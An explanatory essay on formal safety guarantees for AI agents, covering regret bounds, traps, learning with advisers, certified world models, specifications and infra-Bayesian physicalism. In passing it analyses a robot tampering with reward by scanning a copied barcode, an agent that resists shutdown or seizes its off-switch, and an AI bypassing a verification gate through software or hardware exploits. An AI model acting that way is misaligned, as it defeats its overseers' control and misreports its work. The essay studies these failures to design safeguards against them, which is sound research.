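The gap between 6.67 and 6.08 is unexplained good luck. The outcome is better than the law requires, and the agent can give up the difference without breaking its guarantee. Matolcsi illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand but has no laws about anything else, so it expects the rest of the world to be as bad as possible. When the rain stops, it suspects a trick to lure it to the stove and keeps its hand away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more than an unburnt hand, and nothing the agent believes can explain them, so it has no plan for this situation and might as well touch the stove.

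One proposed solution is to add laws such as "the stove burns, and everything else causes a loss of at most 3 per step on average", with many different numbers in place of the 3. Matolcsi objects that an average must be taken over some period. If the period is fixed, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate the law. If the period is the agent's whole life, the law has to depend on how long the agent lives, and such laws can make learning impossible. An example is the law that the stove will burn the agent for the first half of its life and then turn things to gold. The agent would have to spend half its life burning its hand to find out whether this was true.

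In the comments on the post, Kosoy replied that an agent sometimes has to touch the stove to learn, just as early chemists had to do things that looked foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already learned about the stove, and that it was strange for the weather to cancel the guarantee. Kosoy accepted that a regret bound doesn't forbid touching the stove, but she expected a natural algorithm to pick a plausible hypothesis and follow the best policy for it. Such an algorithm would touch the stove only if doing so was part of the best policy for some plausible hypothesis.

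Kosoy then looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude the behaviour, using the law that permits everything. Suppose a bad observation carries a loss of 1 and a wasteful action a loss of 0.1. "Never take the wasteful action" is an optimal policy under this law, but so is "take it only after a good observation", because in the worst case there are no good observations. A little random noise would make the first policy better, since good observations would sometimes occur and the second policy would then waste actions. The difficulty was that several laws can be true at once, and the best policy for one may not be the best for another. For example, the wasteful action might cause the good observations. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to keep touching the stove occasionally, because it can never be sure that there is no hidden benefit.

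Matolcsi's other example shows that the choice of prior also matters. The bits spell out a promise in Morse code that if the agent takes the wasteful action until a certain step, a long run of good observations will follow. The agent complies and gets nothing. The bits then spell out an apology and another promise. A Bayesian agent can fall for this repeatedly if its prior gives reasonable weight to worlds where such promises are kept and very little to worlds where the messages appear for any other reason. Each broken promise refutes one hypothesis, but another hypothesis still predicts that the next promise will be kept. The agent can waste a substantial part of its life this way, even though its policy is optimal for its prior and no single promise has permanent consequences.

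An infra-Bayesian agent can make the same mistake. Suppose the only laws in its class that require the messages also require the promises in them to be kept. Any other law would have to leave the world free to choose the message bits, and an adversarial world with that freedom would do more damage by sending bad observations instead. So the agent concludes that the promises will be kept. A prior that favours simple laws might prevent this. But some results on sequence prediction suggest that such a prior might also protect the classical agent, so it's not clear that infra-Bayesianism has an advantage here.

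Matolcsi judges the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", although the theory is "better equipped" than classical learning theory to provide them. That seems fair, because when the class doesn't contain the exact truth, the classical guarantee gives nothing, while the infra-Bayesian one still gives whatever the true laws in the class can support. Infra-Bayesian theory lacks a description of a class of laws detailed enough to be useful in the real world and small enough for an agent to handle. Matolcsi doubts that much can be learned about this from theory.

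Kosoy is more optimistic. She argued that a prior over all programs with limited computing resources would almost suffice, but that it is computationally hard to use. The success of deep learning across many domains suggests to her that a rich and tractable prior exists. She also thinks that agents could reason about hypotheses symbolically, as people do. These are reasons for hope, but they don't identify a hypothesis class that is both rich and tractable. The bounds that Appel and Kosoy proved two years later show how fast an agent can approach its benchmark, but not how high that benchmark would be in a world that nobody can model.

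### Finding out that the model is wrong

The two programmes differ most in what happens once a system that relies on a false assumption is in use. With the hospital's false limit for route B, it takes an average of about 950 runs, with about three collisions, for the evidence to favour the real collision rate over the engineers' figure by 1,000 to 1. By then a learner has good reason to drop any law that contains the false limit and rely on the others, although the regret theorem doesn't guarantee that it will change its behaviour so soon. The certificate isn't changed by this evidence, because it is a proof about the model.

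A monitor that counts collisions can do the same calculation and stop the robot at the same point, so a certified system can detect that its model is wrong as early as the learner can. Whether the hospital uses a certified system, the learner or a guardrail like Bengio's, it will have had about three collisions by then. The certified system then depends on a backup designed in advance or on engineers who can write a better model. The learner can continue without either if its class contains a true law, and the guardrail can if one of its theories is true. If the class contains no true law, the learner also needs the engineers.

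## Mistakes that cannot be undone

The delivery robot could learn from its collisions because staff repaired the damage before the next run. A trap is an action whose bad consequences cannot be reversed, such as one that ruptures the reactor. If an agent can recognise a trap only by trying it, no learning algorithm is guaranteed to have low regret.

### Two environments that no agent can learn

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a small example in which an agent first moves either left or right, and nothing it does afterwards affects its losses. In the first environment, going left leads to a loss of 0 on every later step, and going right leads to a loss of 1. The second environment is the same with the moves swapped.

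Suppose the agent goes left with probability $p$. The best policy in either environment has no loss, so the agent's average regret per step is $1-p$ in the first environment and $p$ in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, and a coin toss gives 0.5 in both. The class is not learnable because even with a longer lifetime, the agent finds out which environment it is in only when it can no longer use the information.

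The infra-Bayesian version has the same problem. Each environment is also a law whose credal sets each contain a single distribution, and the law's maximin value is what the best policy would earn. Any class that contains both laws is therefore unlearnable. A wider law that permits both environments doesn't help either. Under that law, no policy can secure more than half the maximum reward. Tossing a coin secures exactly half, so an agent that does this has no regret with respect to the wider law, but it still suffers the permanent loss half the time. Matolcsi notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good model of what an agent should do when there might be traps, and that infra-Bayesianism isn't meant to provide one.

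Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with low regret on sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore by sometimes acting at random. If an agent picks one of ten actions at random on 1% of its steps, and one of the ten is a trap, it has a 0.1% chance of entering the trap on each step. Within 10,000 steps, the chance is above 99.99%.

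### Resets and ways back

Regret theorems avoid this problem by assuming that no mistake is permanent. Appel and Kosoy, for example, divide time into episodes and reset the environment after each one.

Some theorems do without resets and instead define regret relative to the best policy from the state the agent has already reached. Once the reactor has ruptured, no policy can earn anything, so the agent has no further regret. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that an agent counts as a success by this standard even if its own actions have permanently limited it to low reward.

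The other common assumption is that the environment is communicating, meaning that it has finitely many states and the agent can reach any state from any other with probability 1. Every class of such environments is learnable, even if the agent can't observe the state directly. An agent that lives long enough can try everything, find its way back, and still have most of its life left to use what it has learned.

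A board game or a simulation can easily meet either condition, but a reactor that stays ruptured meets neither. If the owners can rebuild it in a year, a rupture is no longer a trap in the mathematical sense, and the theorem applies. But the theorem guarantees only that the average regret shrinks as the agent's lifetime grows without limit. In a plant that lasts 40 years, each rebuild takes up 2.5% of the lifetime, so an agent that needs 20 ruptures to learn to avoid them loses half the plant's lifetime to rebuilding.

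Rebuilding a reactor doesn't bring back anyone who died. Hospital staff can repair a robot between runs, but they can't undo a patient's permanent injury. The regret bound would still hold, because the injury doesn't affect the rewards from later runs.

Kosoy considers both assumptions unacceptable for controlling a spaceship or performing surgery, unless a simulation is good enough to train the system reliably.

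### Refusing an action without trying it

The verifier could calculate the reactor's 1.1% bound before any rupture had happened because the world model already listed "ruptured" as a state the reactor could not leave. A verifier can therefore reject an irreversible action the first time an AI proposes it.

This works only if the model already describes the danger. Suppose the model permits both environments in the left-or-right example. The worst case is then certain disaster for either move and a 50% risk of disaster for a coin toss, so the verifier can't certify any of them. It can certify an action only if the engineers know which environment is real, or if another option, such as staying put, is safe under the model.

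Caution can also block safe improvements. Suppose a new catalyst would raise the reactor's output by 20%, but the engineers can say only that the chance of it causing a rupture is between 0 and 5%. If the specification allows at most 1%, the verifier rejects the catalyst. If the real chance is zero, the plant loses the extra output unnecessarily, and the engineers will never learn this from running the plant because the catalyst is never used there. They would have to narrow the range some other way, perhaps by testing the catalyst in a small reactor whose loss would be acceptable.

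Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss specifications that are deliberately stricter than safety requires. One example requires the AI to have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. Such a rule would block many useful actions along with the traps.

Refusing to act can be dangerous, so the self-driving car needs its backup controller. The gate has to check that the backup will still work after the next action. Suppose the sensors can detect obstacles up to 60 metres ahead, the road is clear for that distance, and the backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and 90 metres from 30. The gate must therefore keep the car below about 24.5 metres per second, even if the road is empty.

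The backup needs its own certificate, and its risk counts towards the total. In the reactor, up to 5% of shutdowns fail and cause a rupture, so the engineers can't treat shutting down as risk-free.

### Learning with an adviser

An agent can't avoid traps without prior knowledge. Kosoy argues that assuming it has such knowledge is not such a strong assumption, because people already have the knowledge for any task they can do. The challenge is to transfer that knowledge to the algorithm. Engineers can write it down mathematically, as in a world model, or a person can help the agent while it learns. Kosoy prefers the second way because human knowledge is often intuitive and hard to formalise.

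In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act for itself or let an adviser choose the action, which it then observes. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The agent has $N$ hypotheses, one of which correctly describes both the environment and the adviser.
- In every state, the adviser never enters a trap and has a probability above $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

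The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while before picking again. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser.

This solves the left-or-right problem with a single delegation. The adviser would never go right in the first environment or left in the second, so neither move passes the check and the agent delegates. The agent then learns from the adviser's choice which environment it is in.

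The agent discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, which means it plans over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, its regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

$$C\left(N^6 \ln N\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+A\Big)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $A$ is the number of actions, and $\bar t$ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. The number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Over 100 million steps, the last factor in the regret bound is 0.01, but with only ten hypotheses the terms in $N$ multiply it by about 39. It would take about 230 trillion steps to bring that product down to 0.01.

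The adviser doesn't have to be very good at the task. If there are no traps, even an adviser who acts at random meets the assumption for a small enough $\epsilon$, and the agent will learn to act optimally. But if the adviser finds the best action only once in 10,000 tries, that rate contributes a factor of about 10 to the regret bound and about 1,000 to the bound on delegations.

The adviser has to be perfectly safe. If the adviser takes a deadly risk and no harm results, the agent drops every hypothesis under which the adviser would never take that risk, and the agent may then take the same risk. The theorem also assumes realizability, an assumption that infra-Bayesian laws were meant to avoid.

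### Pessimism about new events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can also ask a mentor. The agent has a prior over a countable class of world models, which can be as large as the set of all computable ones. At each step, it selects the most probable models until they cover a share $\beta$ of its posterior, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case value across them. It defers to the mentor if that value is zero, and sometimes when the mentor seems likely to do much better. In the left-or-right example, if the selected models include both environments, both moves have a worst-case value of zero, so the agent lets the mentor choose.

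The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For such an event $E$, imagine a model that matches the real environment until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Let $w_E$ be the prior probability of this model. Then

$$P(\text{the agent is ever the first to cause } E) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

Until $E$ happens, this gloomy model makes the same predictions as the true model, so their probabilities rise and fall together. The limit on how far the true model's probability can fall, which Bengio and colleagues also use, therefore applies to the gloomy model too. While the gloomy model remains on the list, any policy that would cause $E$ straight away has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. If $w_E$ is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.99999999.

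The designers don't need to define harm or even think of $E$ in advance, whereas guaranteed-safe AI needs a safety specification. But the theorem applies equally to good and bad events, so the agent is as reluctant to cause an unprecedented cure as an unprecedented disaster. The theorem also exempts anything the mentor does, so it rules out a catastrophe only if the mentor can be relied on not to cause one.

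Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's classes include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that real rewards never fall below some positive level. They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's would from the same situation, and that the chance of deferring to the mentor shrinks to zero. They don't show how quickly either happens, and the agent is intractable to compute unless its class of models is very simple.

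### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

A shrinking average regret is a poor target when a single mistake can be fatal. Total regret of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps is good by the usual standards, but if each unit of regret is a catastrophe, that allows 1,000 catastrophes in a million steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore require the total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's as $T$ grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

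"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that there are cases where any agent is almost sure to cause a catastrophe if the fraction of steps on which it asks a mentor for help approaches zero, even if the mentor can avoid catastrophe with certainty. An agent can ask this rarely and still avoid catastrophe if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The proof also assumes local generalization, which means that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent asks for help whenever it has not seen the mentor take the action it is considering in a similar enough situation.

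The 2025 paper gives a more general proof and extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, and they compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that ruins its prospects gets no credit for making the best of them. The average regret and the share of steps with a question both shrink roughly like

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)},$$

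where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. After 100 million steps, this is 0.01 for one dimension but 0.43 for ten, so an agent that needs ten numbers to describe its situation might still be asking for help nearly half the time.

This agent is guaranteed only to match its mentor, while Kosoy's can surpass its adviser. But Kosoy's bound requires a finite number of states, so with enough time Kosoy's agent could ask about every one of them. In the real world, an agent may never see exactly the same situation twice.

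Local generalization depends on safety knowledge, because somebody has to supply a measure of similarity that reflects the dangers. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as similar. The agent would apply what it had learned from one to the other without asking for help.

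Plaut, Zhu and Russell discuss two methods that work without a mentor and can satisfy safety limits the agent doesn't know at first. Both need a starting policy that is already known to be safe, periodic resets, and observations of the safety cost of the agent's actions.

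## What the guarantees say about goals

An agent that learns from a mentor adopts the mentor's idea of what is dangerous. Without a mentor, somebody has to write the goal down. Appel and Kosoy's theorem needs a reward formula that the agent knows from the start, and a certificate needs a safety specification. Both proofs take these as given, so neither can show that they express what people meant.

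Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* (2021) how a performance guarantee can become a safety guarantee. If the AI's objective is to avoid killing anyone, a proof that it will score well is also a proof that it won't kill many people. The hard part is finding such an objective. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for the real goal may fail once an AI optimises it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a hospital could measure harm by counting incident reports. The count normally rises and falls with injuries, but a robot could also lower it by keeping staff too busy to write reports.

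### What rewards and specifications can express

A safety specification can be a reward function with an upper limit, but it can also state requirements that rewards usually can't. Suppose two equally urgent patients call the delivery robot at the same moment, and the hospital wants each of them to have at least a 40% chance of being served first. A robot that always serves patient A first fails, and so does one that always serves patient B first. A robot that tosses a coin passes. But no reward for the outcome can rank the coin toss above both of the others, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. A specification can simply state the two probabilities. (The designers could make "toss a coin" a separate action and reward that, but then they would be prescribing a method instead of a result.)

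Probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time and chance, can express rules such as "with probability at least 0.99, the robot does not enter the isolation ward until someone has disinfected it". Appel and Kosoy's theorem can handle such rules because a round can be a whole episode, with a reward of 1 if the episode follows the rule and 0 if it breaks it. A reward that depends only on the current step can't capture the order of events.

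Other requirements are harder to turn into rewards. "No patient ends up worse off than they would have been without the robot" is counterfactual, meaning it depends on something that didn't happen. "A visitor who watches the robot can't work out whose medicine it is carrying" is a property of a set of runs. No single run can violate it, so the verifier has to compare runs that differ only in whose medicine the robot is carrying.

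This flexibility makes the world model harder to build. To check the counterfactual condition, the verifier needs a model that can predict how each patient would have fared without the robot.

### Why a specification needs an upper limit

Dalrymple and colleagues exclude specifications with no upper limit, such as "deliver as many parcels as possible", because it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, leaving no further pressure to optimise. An AI with an unlimited goal could always gain something from more robots, more electricity and more control over the building. If the goal is for at least 650 of 1,000 parcels to arrive, the AI gains nothing by delivering a 651st.

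An upper limit alone isn't enough, though, because an AI that maximised the *probability* of 650 deliveries could keep adding spare robots to raise it from 0.999 to 0.9999. It would lose that incentive only if some lower probability, such as 0.99, were good enough. A certificate can work with such a threshold. Appel and Kosoy's rewards also have an upper limit, but low regret requires the agent's average reward to approach the highest level that any true law guarantees.

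### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The examples here apply the levels to the delivery robot:

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | |
| 1 | A panel of people judges the system | Nurses watch recordings of the robot and rate them |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | "Don't hurt anyone" |
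| 3 | A hand-written formula for a limited property | At most a 10% chance of a collision in 1,000 runs |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks define some of the terms | A limit on the chance of disturbing "a patient in distress", where a network decides who is in distress |
| 5 | A formula built from parts that AI wrote and people checked | Separate rules for each ward, all checked by staff |
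| 6 | A hand-written formula for a comprehensive property | A full definition of harm to a patient |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in all contexts | |

Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications, such as those for collision avoidance and medical device software. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens would also be feasible and useful in the near term.

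It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read a black-box model's beliefs.

Level 4 avoids some of this work by letting a network learn a concept that nobody can define. The proof then bounds the chance of disturbing anyone the network classifies as distressed. If the network overlooks patients who suffer quietly, the proof is still valid but doesn't protect them. Learning the whole goal from people's behaviour has a similar weakness, because most kinds of data, even in infinite amounts, fit several reward functions.

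Sometimes engineers can avoid the problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole system. Nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian, but "the car doesn't hit anything" is fairly easy to formalise.

The regret theorem applies to rewards from any of these sources. The bound is the same whether designers use a hand-written formula or the output of a trained network.

### An agent that tampers with its own observations

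Suppose each ward has a barcode by its door, and the delivery robot earns its reward by scanning the barcode when it drops off a parcel. The robot learns to scan a copy of the barcode at the depot, so it earns the full reward of 1 on every run without delivering anything.

If the benchmark is 0.9, the value of the busy corridor, this robot exceeds it, so low regret permits tampering. Worse, the hypothesis class may include a true law under which scanning the copy always earns a reward of 1, which raises the benchmark to 1. If honest deliveries succeed only 90% of the time, a robot that delivers parcels honestly then falls short by 0.1 per run, and low regret requires tampering in the long run.

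A certificate can exclude this behaviour. Suppose the specification requires a probability of at least 99% that 650 or more of 1,000 parcels *arrive*, and the world model tracks both parcels and scans. A robot that stays in the depot then fails, while one that always takes the quiet route passes, because on average at least 70% of parcels sent that way arrive.

But the specification and the model both have to be right. If the specification counts scans, the robot in the depot passes. If the specification counts parcels but the model treats every scan as a delivery, the robot still passes, and the proof is valid in the model. The hospital's original specification wouldn't help either, because it covered only collisions.

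### Goals about the world

A more basic limitation, which Kosoy described to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), is that the usual framework can reward an agent only for what it observes, while people care about the suffering of someone they can't see. Learning theorists have made progress on rewards that the agent can't observe, but the 2025 regret theorem doesn't cover such rewards.

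*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes a more radical solution. It describes the universe from the outside, with the agent as one part of it, and defines goals in terms of which computations the universe runs and their results. On this view, a person's experience is a computation in their brain, so an agent can value that experience even when it doesn't observe the person.

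The bridge transform is a procedure that determines which programs are running by checking whether the physical world would look different if a program had a different output. Suppose a lamp lights up with probability 0.9 if a program's output is 1, and with probability 0.3 if it is 0. The difference is 0.6, so under the transform the program is running with probability at least 0.6. If the lamp were equally likely to light up either way, and nothing else depended on the output, the program might not be running at all.

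An agent with such a goal gains nothing by scanning a copied barcode. But the theory doesn't distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it, which creates a different loophole. Kosoy accepts that a simulated world full of paperclips would satisfy an agent whose goal is paperclips just as well as a real one. A hospital that wants parcels delivered to its wards would need some way to specify that simulated deliveries don't count.

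### The monotonicity objection

The bridge transform in the 2021 theory can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might reveal a hidden process that runs it. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it has to treat any program it would like to prevent as already running, whatever it does. Its goals can therefore only favour more computation over less. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

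Under the framework, the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and no world can contain so much suffering that it would be better if it didn't exist. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must regard its death as the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down. Matolcsi objected that such an agent would create a hell in exchange for an ice cream, and considered the framework a failure for this reason.

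Kosoy and Appel acknowledged the problem from the start and offered several possible answers. People may not be perfect physicalists, and then their preferences need not obey the principle. An agent can also never be certain that death is the end, so it might still rank death above the worst outcome. Perhaps the odd consequences should just be accepted. Kosoy later suggested to Matolcsi that in a finite universe a hell takes up room that a heaven could use. That would discourage pointless torture, but not forced labour that let the agent build more heavens later.

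*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics, replaces the bridge transform with a better version, which can determine that a program is not running. The agent can therefore prefer that certain programs not run.

The drawback is that learning more can overturn a confident conclusion. In a world with only one possible physical state, an agent that knows nothing about a program's output concludes that the program definitely isn't running. If it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running. Under the old transform, more information could only narrow the possibilities. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn.

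Nobody has proved whether it does. The theorems so far are about the transforms themselves. For example, the original transform always exists and doesn't change the agent's initial beliefs about physics. There are no regret bounds for physicalist agents, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this the biggest gap in the theory. The bounds that Appel and Kosoy proved in 2025 are for agents with ordinary rewards, so they can't be combined with these richer goals to give a single guarantee.

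### Whose goals should the AI serve?

Kosoy's alignment proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, would have the AI work out people's goals itself. For each hypothesis about the universe, it would use the bridge transform to find out which programs are running and look for agents among them. It would then pick out its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from ever running, such as its developers. It would then identify which precursors are human, infer their goals and act on some combination of those goals.

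To infer goals, the proposal builds on a measure of intelligence from *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. For a given goal, an agent's intelligence is

$$g = -\log_2 \Pr(\text{a random policy does at least as well as the agent}).$$

If one random policy in 1,024 achieves a goal as well as a person does, the person's score $g$ for that goal is 10. The AI would look for a simple goal that gives the person a high score. Someone who walks to the station at 7:40 every morning is far better than a random policy at catching the 7:50 train, but no better at feeding the ducks, so catching the train is the more plausible goal.

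No theorem shows that this procedure would find the right people or the right goals. Its definitions of an agent, a precursor and a human are also a kind of specification, and they could be wrong like any other. Kosoy hopes people will eventually build a superintelligence along these lines, but only after much more work on the theory and its assumptions.

Guaranteed-safe AI leaves the choice of goals to people, but a certified system could also learn what someone wants. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows. A verifier could check that the AI benefits the person in this game. The world model would then have to describe how people's actions reflect their preferences, so the certificate would depend on that description.

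### Which system does the proof cover?

The reactor's certificate covered any AI behind the gate, but the regret theorem covers only the algorithm that Appel and Kosoy analysed. A company that trained a network on the same reward would need a further argument that the network performs about as well as the algorithm before it could rely on the bound.

Matolcsi doubts that there will be such an argument in time. He grants that idealised theories can sometimes predict what messy systems do. For example, perfect chess play is too hard to compute, but it is easy to prove that a perfect player would never fall for a four-move checkmate, and strong players don't either. But he expects the first dangerous AI systems to be more like Napoleon, who had goals and changed his mind when the evidence changed, but mostly relied on rules of thumb. A better mathematical theory of rational agents wouldn't have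 helped the British generals predict what he would do next.

Kosoy had already responded to a similar doubt in her comments on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*. She argued that to count as reasonable, a reinforcement learning algorithm must have low regret in the long run relative to *some* natural prior. She thinks deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks, meets this condition, although nobody can yet describe the right prior or how fast the regret shrinks.

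She may well be right, but a bound of this kind gives little assurance until somebody specifies the prior and the rate. The prior determines which environments the bound covers, and the rate determines how soon it takes effect, which could be after a day or a million years.

Byrnes also questions whether a regret bound can indirectly show that an AI won't seize control of its off-switch. The argument would be that seizing it would make the AI score badly, so a proof that the AI scores well rules this out. He suspects that an AI capable of inventing new concepts has to plan its own thinking, and that such planning could lead it to protect itself from being switched off. If so, nobody could prove the bound without first solving that problem. Kosoy agrees that such an AI would have to plan its thinking and is trying to include this in her theory, but she doesn't think it invalidates her approach.

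Both guarantees also assume that the system acts only through its intended outputs. An AI might exploit a bug in the operating system to send messages over the internet, bypassing the gate. Kosoy has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. One proposal they describe would therefore extend the proofs to the sensors, memory and processors.

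## Computing the guarantees and testing them

A bound on harm or regret has little practical value if computing it takes longer than the system will be in use. Appel and Kosoy's theorems bound how much reward an agent loses while it learns, but not how long it takes to compute each choice.

### The cost of low regret

In a robust decision process, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm treats the policy for a whole episode as a single action. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are $5^{100}$ ways to assign an action to every state at every step, or about $10^{70}$. A good algorithm might not have to compare them one by one, but Appel and Kosoy left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can keep the regret growing like $\sqrt{T}$. Such an algorithm exists for games where the player sees the opponent's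 actions, but in a robust process the agent never sees which distribution its "opponent" picked from each credal set.

The closest later result gets the regret right but not the running time. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, return to the games with hidden actions that Tian and colleagues studied. Over $K$ episodes, their algorithm has a regret of at most

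$$\tilde{O}\big(H^{3/2} S\sqrt{AK}\big).$$

Neither Appel and Kosoy's result nor Liu and colleagues' result implies the other. Appel and Kosoy let nature respond to the action the agent has just taken, whereas Liu and colleagues' opponent has to move at the same time as the player. But Liu and colleagues use a higher benchmark, which replaces the worst the opponent could do in each state with the worst it actually did.

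Liu's algorithm keeps a separate table for every combination of losses it might predict for the states, up to $(HK+1)^S$ tables. For $S=10$ states, $H=5$ steps and $K=1{,}000$ episodes, that limit is about $10^{37}$. Liu and colleagues list a polynomial-time version as an open problem. A month earlier, Kosoy and Pathak still hoped for efficient learners in the 2025 setting.

The faster algorithms keep one running estimate for each state, and these estimates can lag behind the opponent. Suppose the loss in a state is 0 in each of the first 990,000 episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. The running average never rises above 0.01, so the estimated losses over those last episodes add up to only about 50, while the real losses add up to 10,000. Forgetting old observations sooner reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. For one algorithm of this type, Liu and colleagues proved that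 changing how quickly it forgets can't bring the regret below the order of $K^{2/3}$.

Kosoy and Pathak did find a polynomial-time learner with $\sqrt{T}$ regret, for a narrow class of problems. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each law is a set of linear equations that connect the action to the average outcome. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of action and average outcome it considers plausible. It repeats an action until the average outcome strays too far from the ellipsoid, then stretches the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each stretch at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so there are only about $\log T$ of them. A block of $n$ rounds with the same action costs roughly $\lambda + n/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a number that the designers choose. The blocks together cost about

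$$\lambda \log T + \frac{T}{\lambda},$$

and setting $\lambda = \sqrt{T}$ gives the result. Kosoy and Pathak had a bound of $T^{2/3}$ until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it.

Small changes to this class make the problem NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known polynomial-time solution. For example, replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, would leave even an agent that knew the true law with no efficient way to find the best action. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a class where finding the best action is easy once the law is known, but learning is still hard.

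Better algorithms have not yet made such problems tractable. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reports that an OpenAI model found an algorithm that solves 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, in time that grows roughly like $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$, where $n$ is the number of variables. This refuted a well-known conjecture that the time must be fully exponential. For 1,000 variables, though, the formula still gives about $e^{380}$ steps.

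### What cheap proofs change

Verification also becomes harder as the world model grows, because each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states. Twenty facts give about a million states, which existing tools can sometimes handle in under a minute, but 60 facts give about $10^{18}$. A neural network that controls a power grid is even harder to verify because its inputs vary continuously. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of the British research programme of that name, proposes letting AI search for certificates in such cases and using a small, trusted program to check them. The four numbers that certified the reactor are a small example of such a certificate.

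AI made the search for proofs far more powerful in 2026. Aaronson describes two proofs that came in a form the proof checker Lean can verify. One is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding approximate solutions. The other proves a conjecture about quantum computing that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson said he believed the second proof before he understood it, partly because Lean had certified it and partly because experts had gone through it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks trying to understand OpenAI's proof.

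A verifier can benefit from this directly, because people don't need to understand a certificate that a sound checker has accepted, only the statement it proves. Mathematicians had agreed for years on the statement of the Unique Games Conjecture, but the engineers at the chemical plant have to write their own, including the claim that a throttled reactor ruptures with a probability of at most 0.05 per minute. No proof checker can confirm that number, and if it is wrong, a better prover will only derive the wrong bound sooner.

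Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof search improves, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. AI can speed up that work, but some evidence takes time to collect. To show with 95% confidence that a rupture happens less than once in 10,000 minutes, the engineers need about 30,000 minutes (three weeks) of operation without one, and a faster prover doesn't shorten that time.

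### Infra-Bayesian agents on small problems

Aryal and colleagues kept the computation manageable by choosing problems with no states to plan through and very few hypotheses. Their agent stores only the corners of its sets of hypotheses, and its updates never create new corners. Each corner is a probability distribution with a weight and an offset. When an observation rules out part of the agent's original plan, the agent adds the value of that part to the offset. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start.

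The first experiment checked the code. An infra-Bayesian agent with a single corner should behave exactly like a Bayesian one, and it did in four problems with two options each.

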